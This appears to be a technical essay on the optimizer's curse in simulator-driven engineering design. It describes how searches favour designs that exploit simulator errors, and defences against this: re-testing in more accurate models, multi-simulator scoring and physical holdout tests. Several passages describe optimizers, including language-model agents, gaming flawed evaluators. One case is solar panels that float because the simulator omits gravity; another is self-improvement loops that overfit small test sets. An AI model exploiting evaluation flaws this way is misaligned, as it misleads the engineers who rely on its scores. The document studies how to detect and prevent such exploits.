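# Cross-checking designs across independent simulators and physical holdout tests

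## Why a search against one simulator favours designs the simulator gets wrong

Engineers use computer simulators to judge designs before building them, whether the design is an aircraft wing, a molecule, a robot's controller or the settings of a chemical plant. A simulator predicts how well a design will perform, either by solving physical equations or by applying a model learned from data. When a run takes little computing time, a program called an optimizer can try thousands of designs in the simulator and keep the ones that score best. Some optimizers mutate and recombine earlier designs, others follow the slope of the score, and the newest are language models that write each design as code.

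A design can score high because it is good or because a mistake in the simulator happens to favour it. The second kind is called an exploit, and it works badly or not at all once built. To guard against exploits, engineers re-test promising designs in more accurate models, score them in separately built simulators, look for designs on which those simulators disagree, and run physical tests that the optimizer had no chance to tune to. These methods all address a statistical problem that arises even with a single simulator whose errors average out to zero.

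### Two ways for a simulator to be wrong

In *Inverse Design for Fluid-Structure Interactions using Graph Network Simulators* (2022), Allen, Lopez Guevara and colleagues set up a typical search. One task was to shape a landscape, represented as a grid of heights, so that a stream of water runs into two pools. A program turns the heights into a starting scene, the simulator computes the water's motion step by step, a reward function measures how close the water ends up to the pools, and the optimizer adjusts the heights and repeats the process. The score doesn't distinguish water that would really reach a pool from water that reaches it only in the simulation. Their simulator was a neural network, and they warn that such models must be robust because optimizers "will exploit unreliable regions in the state space".

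Engineers check simulators in two steps, verification and validation. Pathmanathan (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation for medical devices*, describes verification as checking whether the programmers implemented the mathematical model correctly and how large the numerical error is, and validation as checking whether the model represents the real world accurately. A program for bending beams can solve its equations to ten digits and still give misleading results because the equations leave out cracks, which is a failure of validation. If the equations are right but the program rounds badly, verification has failed.

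NASA's standard for models and simulations (2024) defines the domain of validation as the region of inputs where a simulator's results compare well with what engineers already trust. A simulator will usually still produce numbers outside that region, and an optimizer looking for unusual designs can easily search there.

### Score equals quality plus error

For each design i, write the simulator's score as

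S(i) = q(i) + e(i),

where q is the true quality and e is the simulator's error on that design. The optimizer scores K designs (K is the search budget) and keeps the one with the highest S. A design can reach the top through a high q, through a high e, or through some of both. Picking the highest score therefore also picks for error, and the winner's e will tend to be positive even if the errors of all K designs average zero.

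Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. They were writing about business decisions, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the highest, and they showed that the chosen project should disappoint on average even when every estimate is unbiased. The proof is short. In the version that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out, call the selected design w and the truly best design b. Then

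S(w) − q(w) ≥ S(w) − q(b) ≥ S(b) − q(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as w, and the second holds because w scored at least as high as b. The right-hand side is the error on one fixed design, which averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the average overstatement of the winner cannot be negative. This is true even if the errors are not normally distributed or independent.

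In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate then exceeds that option's true value by 0.85 on average, and with ten options by 1.54. Equal options are the worst case because the choice depends only on the errors. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the overstatement falls to 0.54, and at two standard deviations it falls to 0.21. These last two figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05, which made differences between options seem to reduce the overstatement much more than they do.

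Design searches evaluate very large numbers of candidates. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, used numerical integration to compute the expected largest of K independent standard normal errors. This expected maximum is 3.85 for K = 10,000, 4.86 for a million and 5.71 for a hundred million. If all the designs are equally good, the winner's lead over the average score comes entirely from simulator error.

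The expected maximum of K normal errors is at most σ√(2 ln K), where σ is their standard deviation. For any positive t, the exponential of t times the expected maximum is at most the expected exponential of t times the maximum. That is at most the sum of the expected exponentials of t times each error, which is K·exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives a bound of (ln K)/t + tσ²/2, and choosing t to minimize it gives σ√(2 ln K). *Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) points out that the errors need not be independent for the bound to hold. For K = 10,000 and σ = 1, the bound is 4.29, compared with the exact value of 3.85. DasGupta and colleagues object to the common use of the formula as an estimate, and it does run high, but it is valid as an upper limit.

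### How much of the winner's lead is real

Real designs do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the split for normally distributed quality and error, adapting a formula that animal breeders use to predict the offspring of selected parents. If quality varies with standard deviation s and independent error with standard deviation σ, the true share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is

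s² / (s² + σ²).

When quality varies as much as error does, the share is one half. The numbers below are for s = 1 and 10,000 designs.

| Spread of error (σ) | Winner's lead in score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.30 | 3.44 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| 2 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 6.89 |

The best of the 10,000 designs has a true performance about 3.85 above the average. In the middle row, the design chosen by the search has a true performance of 2.72, but the simulator scores it at 5.44. As the simulator gets less accurate, the chosen design's score rises while its true performance falls.

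Searching more designs does not fix this. In the middle row, going from ten thousand designs to a hundred million raises both the winner's true performance and the simulator's overstatement of it from 2.72 to about 4.04.

Hu and Tang measured the effect in a related setting, where language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the other candidates was between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured advantage. After complete runs, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on questions kept out of the search. With 256 questions, the gap shrank to 1 to 5 points.

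Repeated runs reduce the error when it is largely sampling noise. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) illustrates this with a square-root bound. In its search over language-model software, with 10 to about 30 candidates, running each candidate four times instead of once halves the possible overstatement. Repeated runs don't help with an ordinary physics simulator, because it returns the same score with the same error every time it runs the same design.

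Simulator errors also have structure, which makes the table optimistic. Overrating every design by the same amount is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. Errors that are large in one part of the design space and small elsewhere cause trouble. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a fitted model is accurate on almost all past data but badly biased for one rare kind of input. The model's average error is tiny, but the optimizer chooses the rare input because it has the best predicted outcome. Good average accuracy on ordinary designs is therefore weak evidence that a simulator is accurate on the design a search will return.

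An optimizer that learns from earlier scores can also climb towards such a corner instead of landing in it by chance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) extends the √(2 ln K) bound to adaptive searches, but only if the error on the next design, given the search history, still averages zero and keeps its tails within the assumed limit. This condition fails once the search has found a flaw and proposes variations on it. The overstatement then depends on the size of the flaw and can't be predicted well from K.

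### A solar panel that floats

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, 2026), from Google Research, shows the process from start to finish. The project looked for arrangements of solar cells that collect more energy than a flat panel. A flat panel in Boston does poorly early and late in the day. At seven in the morning on the summer solstice, for example, it catches about a third of the direct sunlight. Work from 2012 had shown that cells on upright and slanted surfaces can outperform a flat panel on the same area of roof.

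Brenner and colleagues reused the simulator from that work. Antigravity, Google's coding agent, got the old code running and found several small errors, which the team corrected. A structure consists of triangular panels inside a box above a flat roof. Every six minutes during daylight, the simulator computes the sun's position, divides each panel into small cells and traces a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shadow. The simulator then works out how much light each cell absorbs, follows reflected light for one bounce, and adds up the energy over the day.

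The optimizer was a language model inside a tree search. It read a program that generates a structure, received the structure's score, and wrote a modified program. The first search soon found designs about four times as efficient as the flat plate. Their panels floated near the top of the box so that light could pass beneath them. The optics may well have been right for panels in those positions, but the simulator did not include gravity, so this was a gap in validation.

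The team addressed this by adding a connectivity check. A program starts from the triangles that touch the ground, moves between triangles that share a corner, and counts how many it reaches. If the count is less than the total, some panels are floating and the design receives a heavy penalty. The check establishes that the panels touch one another, but it doesn't test whether they would withstand wind.

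After that patch, the search again returned high scores, now from slivers less than a millimetre across and from panels stacked almost on top of one another. At such small gaps, floating-point errors made the ray tracer miss surfaces, so solid panels cast no shadow and several layers collected the same light. This was a failure of verification, because the code computed its own geometry incorrectly. Other designs placed panels outside the permitted box, where nothing shaded them. The team added penalties for overlap and enforced the limits of the box.

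Brenner and colleagues describe their method as a loop in which the search proposes structures, the simulator scores them, Antigravity and a human expert check the results for violations of physics, Antigravity writes a patch, and the search starts over. After the patches, the search produced structures that at least look buildable. The best had an open cavity facing south with a dividing wall down the middle, and yielded 2.3 times the energy of the flat panel. That was 2.9 per cent more than the best human design in the comparison, an open cube with the same area of cells.

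All of these final yields come from the patched simulator. A modest error remaining in that simulator could account for the 2.9 per cent margin, and picking the highest scorer out of 200 candidates favours structures whose yields such an error inflates. The result may be correct, but the score alone cannot confirm it.

### Why patching is not enough

Each patch removes the error from one family of designs that somebody has recognised as wrong. The next search then picks the highest-scoring design from all that remain, including those with errors nobody has found. If 10,000 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors are normally distributed, the winner is overestimated by 3.85 standard deviations on average. Removing the 100 most overestimated designs only reduces this to about 2.3.

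Inspectors are also more likely to catch exploits that are easy to see. They are likely to question a floating panel or a sliver thinner than a millimetre, but they have no reason to question a sensible-looking structure that the simulator overrates by five per cent. The cycle of inspecting and patching ends when they find nothing more to object to, which depends as much on their knowledge and patience as on the state of the simulator. Patching is still worth doing because it removes gross errors that would otherwise obscure any real improvement, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the errors that remain.

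Such an estimate has to come from outside the simulator that guided the search. In NASA's standard, the "referent" is whatever engineers compare a simulation with, which can be the real system or a higher-fidelity model. Other models are cheaper than physical tests and can cover many designs, but they help only to the extent that their errors differ from the first simulator's. Physical tests include the omitted gravity and the solid surfaces even if nobody thought to program them, but their cost usually limits them to a few designs.

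## Re-testing promising designs in more accurate models

Many engineering problems have a more accurate simulator that is too slow to use for search. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) assembles 103 aerodynamic design tasks, each with a fast surrogate, which is a statistical model fitted to the outputs of a slower simulator. For a combat aircraft described by 16 numbers, the surrogate takes 1.2 seconds per design on one processor core, while the full airflow simulation takes more than an hour on a high-end graphics chip. The full simulation is too slow for an optimizer that needs thousands of scores, but an engineer can still run it on a handful of designs.

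### Many cheap runs, then a few costly ones

Multi-fidelity search alternates between the fast simulator and the slower, more accurate one. The optimizer scores perhaps 10,000 designs in the fast model, and the engineer re-runs the ten best in the accurate model. A correction fitted to the ten differences in score adjusts the fast model. The optimizer then searches the adjusted model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. The engineer chooses the final design using only scores from the accurate model.

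In the previous section's idealized search, where quality and error vary equally, the top scorer among 10,000 designs had a true performance of 2.72, while the best available design had 3.85. If the engineer re-tests the top ten in a slower model that has no error and keeps the best, the expected true performance rises to about 3.5. Ten runs of the slower model therefore recover roughly two thirds of the loss. If the slower model makes exactly the same errors as the faster one, re-testing changes nothing. Real pairs of models fall between these two cases.

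In ShapeBench, the surrogate for aircraft wing sections has an average drag error as low as 0.37 per cent in smooth flow, measured against a finer solver. When Fazliani and colleagues searched for the section with the most lift per unit of drag, the surrogate and the solver differed by about 9 per cent on the best design and by up to 18 per cent on some others evaluated during the search. Dividing lift by drag magnifies small errors, and the search had moved to the edge of the region where the surrogate is reliable. The benchmark has no finer solver for passenger cars, so when the optimizers all produced cars with visibly drooping rears and very low predicted drag, the team had to rely on diagnostic checks to flag them.

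Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, measured what a costly re-test is worth for genetic circuits, sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell to compute a logical function. A design is a choice of gates from a library that biologists have already measured. Flynn scored all 21,362 combinations in a cheap steady-state model and in several reference models, and defined the loss from trusting the cheap one as

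regret = (best reference score of any design) − (reference score of the cheap model's favourite).

Regret is divided by the range of reference scores, so it is 0 when the low-compute model picks the best design and 1 when it picks the worst. Mean regret was 0.369 over 72 combinations of library, circuit and reference. It was zero in only six combinations and at least 0.5 in 25.

Re-testing removed most of this loss. Mean excess regret was 0.016 when 34 per cent of the computing budget was used to re-score the faster model's top designs, 0.305 with the faster model alone, and 0.034 when the whole budget was used on the reference. Flynn chose the 34 per cent share using the same cases used to measure the result, which biases it somewhat in favour of re-scoring. Case by case, though, re-scoring beat reference-only search 161 times, tied 37 times and lost 162 times. The references also combine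 laboratory measurements of single gates, and nobody tested the whole circuits.

### Fitting the difference between two models

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, set out the standard way to combine a few runs of an expensive program with many runs of a cheap one, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. For a design x, the costly output H is a scaled cheap output L plus a discrepancy:

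H(x) = ρ·L(x) + δ(x).

Here ρ is a scale factor and δ is a function of the design. Both L and δ are Gaussian processes, statistical models that assume similar designs score similarly and predict an untried design's score along with a standard deviation. The form also assumes that once a design's score in the less accurate model is known, that model's scores for other designs add no information about the design's score in the more accurate model.

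Suppose two designs score 10 and 20 in the fast model and 13 and 18 in the more accurate one. Multiplying the fast model's scores by ρ = 0.5 and adding a constant discrepancy δ = 8 fits both designs. A third design that scores 30 in the fast model then gets a corrected score of 23. This correction improves the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Only a discrepancy that varies from design to design can change which design ranks first, so the fit has to capture where the fast model is wrong. That requires running the more accurate model in different parts of the design space.

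A Gaussian process makes this need explicit. In its most common version, a discrepancy of D at one checked design gives a predicted discrepancy of D·exp(−d²/2ℓ²) at distance d, where ℓ is the distance over which designs count as similar. The predicted discrepancy is 61 per cent of D at d = ℓ and 14 per cent at d = 2ℓ. Further out, the predicted score approaches the scaled score from the less accurate model, and only a wide standard deviation indicates that it may be wrong. An optimizer that ignores the standard deviation will treat an unchecked region as if the less accurate model were correct there.

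Flynn tested how accurate fitted discrepancies remain under this kind of movement, using decision trees instead of Gaussian processes. Flynn measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The fitted discrepancy for single-cell performance had an R² between 0.52 and 0.97 on randomly chosen circuits, but between −1.33 and 0.70 on the kind of circuits the optimizer tends to select. For one yeast library, correcting the scores increased their error on those circuits by 34 per cent. The discrepancy for growth burden, the strain a circuit puts on its host cell, was easier to learn and kept a median R² of 0.74 on the designs the search returned. The engineer therefore has to refit the discrepancy as the search moves.

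### Limiting how far the search can go between checks

Alternatively, the search can stay close to the last checked design. In *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues (1998) applied a method from numerical optimization to engineering simulators that require different amounts of computation. Let f be the score from the slower simulator, with lower values better, and let a be the faster model's score after a correction that makes it match f in both value and slope at the current design x. One such correction multiplies the faster model's score by a factor that equals the ratio of the two scores at x and varies linearly around x so that the slopes also match.

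The optimizer then looks for the step s that lowers a the most, but only within a set distance of x, the trust radius. A costly run at x + s gives the ratio of actual to predicted improvement:

r = [f(x) − f(x + s)] / [f(x) − a(x + s)].

If f has fallen, the new design replaces the old one. If r is below a lower threshold, typically 0.10, the radius shrinks to a fraction of the step just taken. If r is above an upper threshold, typically 0.75, the radius grows, up to a fixed maximum. If r is between the thresholds, the radius stays at the length of the last step.

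For example, an engineer might want to lower the peak stress in a bracket by changing the radius of one rounded corner. At 3 mm the accurate model gives 200 megapascals and the fast model gives 160, so the correction factor is 1.25. After the correction, both models give 200 at that radius, and in both the stress there falls by 20 per extra millimetre. The trust radius is 2 mm, so the optimizer may try corners between 1 and 5 mm. It proposes 5 mm, where the corrected fast model predicts 160, but the accurate model gives 204. The predicted improvement was 40 and the actual improvement was −4, so r = −0.1. The engineer keeps the 3 mm corner and halves the trust radius to 1 mm.

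The optimizer next selects a 4 mm corner, with a predicted stress of 180. The more accurate model gives 184, so r = 16/20 = 0.8. The 4 mm corner becomes the current design, the trust radius doubles to 2 mm, and the engineer recomputes the correction at the new corner before searching again.

The rule works because two smooth functions with the same value and slope at a point are nearly equal close to it. If the fast model keeps failing, the radius shrinks until the search reaches a region where the predictions hold. A design that exploits the fast model gives a low r because the predicted improvement doesn't appear in the accurate model. Alexandrov and colleagues show that, from any starting design and under mild smoothness conditions, the search approaches a point where the slope of the accurate model's score is zero, which is normally a local optimum. They also suggest using r to decide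 when to change models, since a high r might justify a faster model and a low r a more accurate one.

The guarantee applies to the more accurate model, not to the physical part. The version described here also requires gradients from that model, which some simulators don't supply, although the framework allows approximate ones.

### When the cheap model is a poor guide

Unlike trust-region methods, which move outward from one design, Bayesian optimization searches the whole space. It fits a Gaussian process to all scores so far and picks the next design by weighing a high predicted score against high uncertainty. The multi-fidelity version also picks which simulator to run.

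*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a second, less reliable source can make a search worse. The objective was a standard test function of six variables, and each run of the second source used a fifth as much of the budget as a run of the objective. The two-level search found good designs sooner than a search using the objective alone when the second source was a biased copy of the objective, but it never caught up when the second source was an unrelated function. Mikkola and colleagues suspect that it used too much of its budget discovering that the two functions were unrelated. When they raised the budget used by each run of the unrelated function to 0.8 of the objective's, one algorithm still spent 82 per cent of its budget on that function on average.

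The comparison counted only designs that the algorithm had run in the high-fidelity source, so the bad source wasted budget but could not inflate the final score the way an exploit would.

Their remedy, rMFBO, runs a cautious search alongside the two-level one. The cautious search always proposes a run of the more accurate model. The algorithm follows the two-level proposal instead only if the two-level model can already predict the result of the cautious run with a standard deviation below a set limit, and the two-level proposal offers enough information for the resources it uses. The cautious search then uses the predicted result in place of a real one. In the experiments, rMFBO kept most of the benefit of good sources and performed close to a single-level search when the sources were useless.

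Mikkola and colleagues also prove a "no harm" theorem. With high probability, and after one extra high-fidelity run, rMFBO's regret exceeds that of the single-level search by at most ε·max(T·M·d^(T+1), 2). Here T is the number of high-fidelity runs the budget allows, d is the number of design variables, M is at least 1 and measures how sensitive the search is to its data, and ε is a tolerance the user sets. The bound grows so fast that with two variables and five runs it is already at least 320ε, so on an objective scaled from 0 to 1, ε has to be below about 0.003 for the bound to be informative. A tolerance that strict makes the algorithm reject almost every low-fidelity run. Mikkola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is useful only in the first rounds, and the support for the method comes from its experiments.

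*Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (Sabanza-Gil, Barbano and colleagues, 2024) examines when adding a less accurate source of data makes a search more efficient. It recommends a source that costs less than a tenth as much as the more accurate one and predicts its results with an R² above 0.8. On three chemistry problems with good low-accuracy sources, the best saving over using the accurate source alone was between 0.56 and 0.68, on a scale where zero means no saving. In one of these problems, the researchers then raised the less accurate source's relative cost from 0.167 to 0.5 and lowered its R² from 0.99 to 0.49. The saving fell from 0.56 to 0.07 with one rule for choosing runs and to −1 with another.

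In *MF-SCBO* (2026), multi-fidelity methods outperformed the single-fidelity baseline overall, but heavy use of the low-fidelity level could take more computation than it saved when the two levels needed similar amounts. *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design* (2026) compares a search that used only a surrogate with one that ran the high-fidelity solver on every candidate, for devices that pass or block a band of frequencies. The surrogate-only search did significantly worse on the blocking devices, likely because passing devices are more common in the design space and therefore in the surrogate's training data.

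Using only the more accurate reference model isn't always best either. In one of Flynn's comparisons, the budget allowed about 32 reference runs, too few for either optimizer to get beyond its starting designs, and the result was worse than with the less accurate model alone. With another library and the same budget, searching with only the reference model did better than searching with only the less accurate one.

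### A stent redesigned by a language model

Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, searched for designs without using the computationally demanding model. They had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, redesign a magnesium stent, a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed vessel open. Doctors crimp a stent onto a balloon, carry it to the narrowing and inflate the balloon, which bends the zigzag struts open at their crowns, the points where the zigzag turns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but its alloys stretch less before breaking than the alloys of permanent stents, so whether the stent is damaged depends largely on the strain in the crowns.

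The search used a reduced model that covers only the expansion and the slight spring-back afterwards. It replaces the balloon with a rigid cylinder, leaves out crimping and damage, and takes about two hours per design. The search scored each design by the 90th percentile of the strains in the stent's 60 crowns, with lower scores being better. Within small tolerances, a valid design had to stay as wide inside as the original, shorten no more during expansion, and use no more metal. The agent could set about 1,650 dimensions, and it read the full strain results of every run before proposing more designs.

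During pilot sessions, while the team was still building the tools, the agent lowered the score from 0.1604 to 0.1181, or by 26 per cent. In a later run that started afresh with the finished tools, it reached 0.1085, a 32 per cent reduction, within 15 simulations, including the one of the original design. To check how much of this could be noise from rebuilding the geometry and mesh, the team made the struts of four designs a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and ran them again. All four scored worse the second time, by 0.0008 to 0.0031, or at most 2 per cent of the original design's score. The team attributes this to having picked the best of several noisy scores.

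The team checked one design from the pilot sessions in an outside model by Steglich and Besson, which simulates full deployment, from crimping through release and expansion to the balloon's withdrawal. The model includes magnesium's different behaviour in tension and compression, the effect of reversing the load, and the growth of tiny pores that leads to fracture. The agent never saw this model. One run took 17 hours for the original stent and 39 hours for the agent's, using 16 to 29 times as much processor time as a reduced run.

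| Measure | Model | Agent's design against the original |
|---|---|---|
| Crown strain, 90th percentile | Reduced | 25% lower |
| Crown strain, 90th percentile | Full | 14% lower |
| Most strained crown | Full | 24% lower |
| Porosity at the most damaged spot | Full | 1.2% against 3.4%, or 63% lower |
| Stent diameter at which that spot begins to fail | Full | 16.1 mm against 15.2 mm |
| Share of metal past the damage threshold | Full | 8.6% against 7.0% |
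| Crimping force | Full | About 16% higher |

The improvement fell from 25 per cent in the reduced model to 14 per cent in the full model, a drop too large for rebuild noise to explain. Crimping and load reversal probably account for some of the drop. The material may too, because the reduced model used the alloy Mg-4Y-3Gd and the full model used ZX10. A single design is not enough to separate these causes.

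The last two rows of the table show drawbacks that the search could not measure. The score counted only the most strained crowns, so the agent spread the strain over more metal, and more of that metal exceeded the threshold. The same score would have rewarded this in a more accurate simulator too. The simulator also left out crimping, so the search could not penalize a stent for needing a high crimping force. At full crimp, facing crowns of the new design also touched each other.

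Both stents began to fail long before they reached their full diameter of about 23 mm. ZX10 is a severe test because it accumulates damage faster than the other alloys in Steglich and Besson's study. Starostina and colleagues leave open whether the reduced model can reliably replace the full one, and a single comparison with the original isn't enough to tell. They did not run the 32 per cent design in the full model, and nobody has built and expanded either of the agent's stents. Still, the check was fair for the design it covered, because the full model was not used to design it.

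### Where the ladder breaks

Re-testing reveals only errors that the two models do not share. Write a design's score in the simpler model as q + c + e₁ and its score in the more accurate model as q + c + e₂, where q is the true quality, c is the shared error, and e₁ and e₂ are the errors specific to each model. Subtracting the first score from the second gives e₂ − e₁, so c cancels. Even a correction that fits this difference perfectly only turns the simpler model's score into the more accurate model's score, which still contains c. Two models of the same part often use the same material data, loads and drawing, and a mistake in any of them contributes to c. A later section covers how large c is for models built by separate teams.

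Using a finer mesh, which divides the part into smaller pieces, is among the simplest ways to make a model more accurate. It leaves the equations unchanged, so it can catch errors of verification but not of validation. In a smaller test, Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, on its own example, a plate with a hole. Tosca's best shape had a peak stress of 95.5 megapascals on its own coarse mesh and 109.4 on a finer one, because the shape contained a sharp step that the coarse mesh could not resolve. In the solar-panel search, a finer geometry calculation would likewise have revealed the stacked slivers but not the floating panels, since neither version included gravity.

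If the simpler model ranks a good design too low, the design never reaches the more accurate one. Flynn's simpler circuit model leaves out the burden on the host cell, and its top design typically ranked at the 55th percentile for growth burden, where a random pick would rank at the 50th. For single-cell performance, its top design ranked at the 93rd. Re-testing a shortlist helps only if the shortlist contains a good design. Running the more accurate model on a few designs from outside the shortlist is one way to check.

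The more accurate model also stops being an independent check once its scores guide the search. A trust-region search converges on an optimum of that model, so the model's errors can affect the result. Flynn's experiments with language models as optimizers suggest that feedback matters. When the language model saw the fast score after each attempt and revised its design, regret rose from 0.60 to 0.74 over five rounds. There was no comparable rise with more attempts when the language model produced them independently and a program kept the top scorer. The same effect should occur when the more accurate model's score goes back to the optimizer, though more slowly because each run takes longer.

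Even without feedback, picking the design that scores best in the more accurate model tends to make its score too favourable. Had the stent team run 15 designs through the full model and reported the best, that design's score would, on average, have been too favourable by up to about 1.7 standard deviations of the model's error, if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Engineers can limit this bias by fixing the design before running the full model, as the stent team did, or by reserving another model or a physical test for the design that scores best in the re-test.

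## Scoring each design in several simulators at once

An engineer can run every candidate design in several simulators during the search and keep the ones that do well in all of them, whereas re-testing applies a second model only to designs that the first already rates highly. The simulators can be equally fast and crude, but they must have different flaws, because then a design that exploits one simulator should get an ordinary score in the others.

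Suppose that three simulators each badly overrate one design in a hundred, independently of one another. In a search over 10,000 designs, each simulator will badly overrate about 100, but there is only about a 1 per cent chance that all three will badly overrate the same design. As with re-testing, errors that all the simulators share go unnoticed. A later section gives the formula for errors that partly overlap.

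### Running one design in many engines

*Design of a Physics Abstraction Layer* (Boeing, 2009), a doctoral thesis on robot control, describes software that lets an engineer define a robot once and run it in any of 13 physics engines. A physics engine is the part of a simulator that computes motion and collisions. Engines handle contact differently. Some, for example, push overlapping bodies apart with a stiff spring, while others solve for the forces that prevent any overlap. Boeing benchmarked engines on friction, bouncing, joints, collisions and stacked objects, and none did well on all of them.

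During a search, the program translates each new design into every engine's format, runs it in all of them, combines the results into one score and breeds new designs from the high scorers. Adding up the raw scores would give some engines too much influence. In Boeing's runs, an engine called Novodex consistently gave higher scores than ODE, the Open Dynamics Engine. Boeing therefore converted each score S to

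z = (S − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that engine's scores in the previous generation of designs. This gives every engine equal weight, whether or not it is equally accurate.

### Rules for combining the scores

The table shows invented scores for four designs, already on a common scale where higher is better. Simulator A has a flaw that the first design exploits, and simulator C wrongly gives the second design a low score. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the three scores.

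| Design | True quality | A | B | C | Mean | Worst | Mean minus spread | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 3 | 15 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 | 3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Underrated | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 | 3.4 | 9 |
| Steady | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Weak | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 | 4 | 4.2 | 5 |

Averaging over three simulators cuts the 12-point error in simulator A to 4 points, but that is still enough to rank the exploit first. If the optimizer can enlarge the error by pushing the same flaw further, the exploit can rank first no matter how many simulators are averaged.

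Ranking by the worst score puts the steady design first and the exploit third, since an exploit now has to score well in every simulator. It also puts the best design last, because a single low score determines its rank. Subtracting the spread from the mean moves the exploit to the bottom. However, the spread is just as large when one simulator's score is too low as when it is too high, so this rule also penalizes the underrated design. The engineer has to choose the weight on the spread, and here any weight above about 0.18 puts the steady design ahead of the exploit.

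The median is the only rule in the table that finds the best design. With three simulators it tolerates one that is badly wrong in either direction, but it fails if two of them share a flaw.

A search can also treat each simulator's score as a separate objective. One design dominates another if it scores at least as well in every simulator and better in at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of designs that no other design dominates. The steady design dominates the weak one, so the weak one is not on the front. The exploit stays on the front because no other design matches its score in simulator A. A Pareto search will therefore keep breeding from exploits unless it has another objective or a final filter to remove them.

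Combining scores reduces the upward bias in the winning score, but none of these rules removes it, even when the simulators share no errors. Suppose 10,000 equally good designs are scored in three simulators with independent normal errors of standard deviation one. If each design is given its mean score, the highest exceeds the true quality by 2.2 on average. If each is instead given its worst score, the excess is about 1.8. With a single simulator, it is 3.85.

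### Walking, swimming and kicking robots

Boeing combined two of these rules. A controller's score was the sum of its normalized scores across the engines, but if the robot fell over in any engine, the controller got zero overall and skipped the remaining engines. The test robot, Andy 2, was about 35 centimetres tall and had two legs with five motors each. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the better controllers, ran for 500 generations with a population of 100.

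Boeing evolved eight gaits in single simulators and eight in several at once, then tried all 16 on the real robot. All eight from the multiple-simulator searches walked, and six did about as well as a gait designed by hand. Only two of the others transferred, and one of those sometimes managed half a step before falling. If the ten successes had been spread at random over the two groups, the chance that they would include all eight multiple-simulator gaits is about 1 in 286, so the difference is probably real even though the experiment is small. The best single-simulator gait still outperformed one of the multiple-simulator gaits, so working in several simulators did not guarantee a good walk.

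The thesis also covers an underwater robot called Mako, which had to follow the wall of a swimming pool at a distance of one metre. One fluid model represented the water as moving particles, and the other applied drag and lift directly to the hull. In the particle model, water could bunch up unrealistically between the robot and the wall and push the robot away, and a controller might learn to exploit this effect. Boeing tested three controllers evolved under a single fluid model, and all three failed in the pool. A controller evolved under both models kept a regular distance from the wall in five trials, apart from one interruption by false sonar readings.

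Boeing found that controllers could work in several physics engines that used the same fluid model and then fail in the water. Changing the engine tested the programming and the numerical method but not the assumption about how water behaves, which required a different fluid model to test. Boeing and Braunl (2012), in *Leveraging multiple simulators for crossing the reality gap*, later presented scoring controllers in several simulators as a way to produce robust ones without using the robot during the search.

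Aerodynamic design offers a similar choice. Most flow solvers used for design approximate turbulence with one of several standard models, and engineers can often switch models within the same program. If a wing's advantage disappears under a second model, it depended on the first model's approximation. An advantage that survives could still come from an error in the mesh or equations that both runs share.

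Eaton, in *Bridging the Reality Gap* (2016), used a second simulator as a filter after the search instead of combining scores during it. The task was to make Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, kick a ball without falling over. A genetic algorithm evolved kicks in the simulator V-REP, which ran the Bullet physics engine, and Eaton then replayed them in Webots, which runs on ODE. Ten kicks with similarly high scores in V-REP gave these results:

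| Behaviour in Webots | Kicks | Stable on the real robot | Not stable on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Shaky or sometimes fell | 3 | 0 | 3 (one still kicked effectively) |
| Consistently unstable | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The Webots replay mostly separated these kicks, which the V-REP score could not do. The test is only preliminary because it used ten kicks from one evolutionary run. Eaton also ran the real robot more slowly than the simulated one to avoid damage.

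### PolySim and the question of shared engines

*PolySim* (Lei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error. Its controllers make a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid copy recorded human movements. PolySim runs many copies of the robot in parallel, some in each simulator, and updates a single controller from all their results, which is close to optimizing the mean score. A translation layer matches friction, motor settings and time steps as closely as each simulator allows, and converts the controller's commands to each simulator's units and joint ranges.

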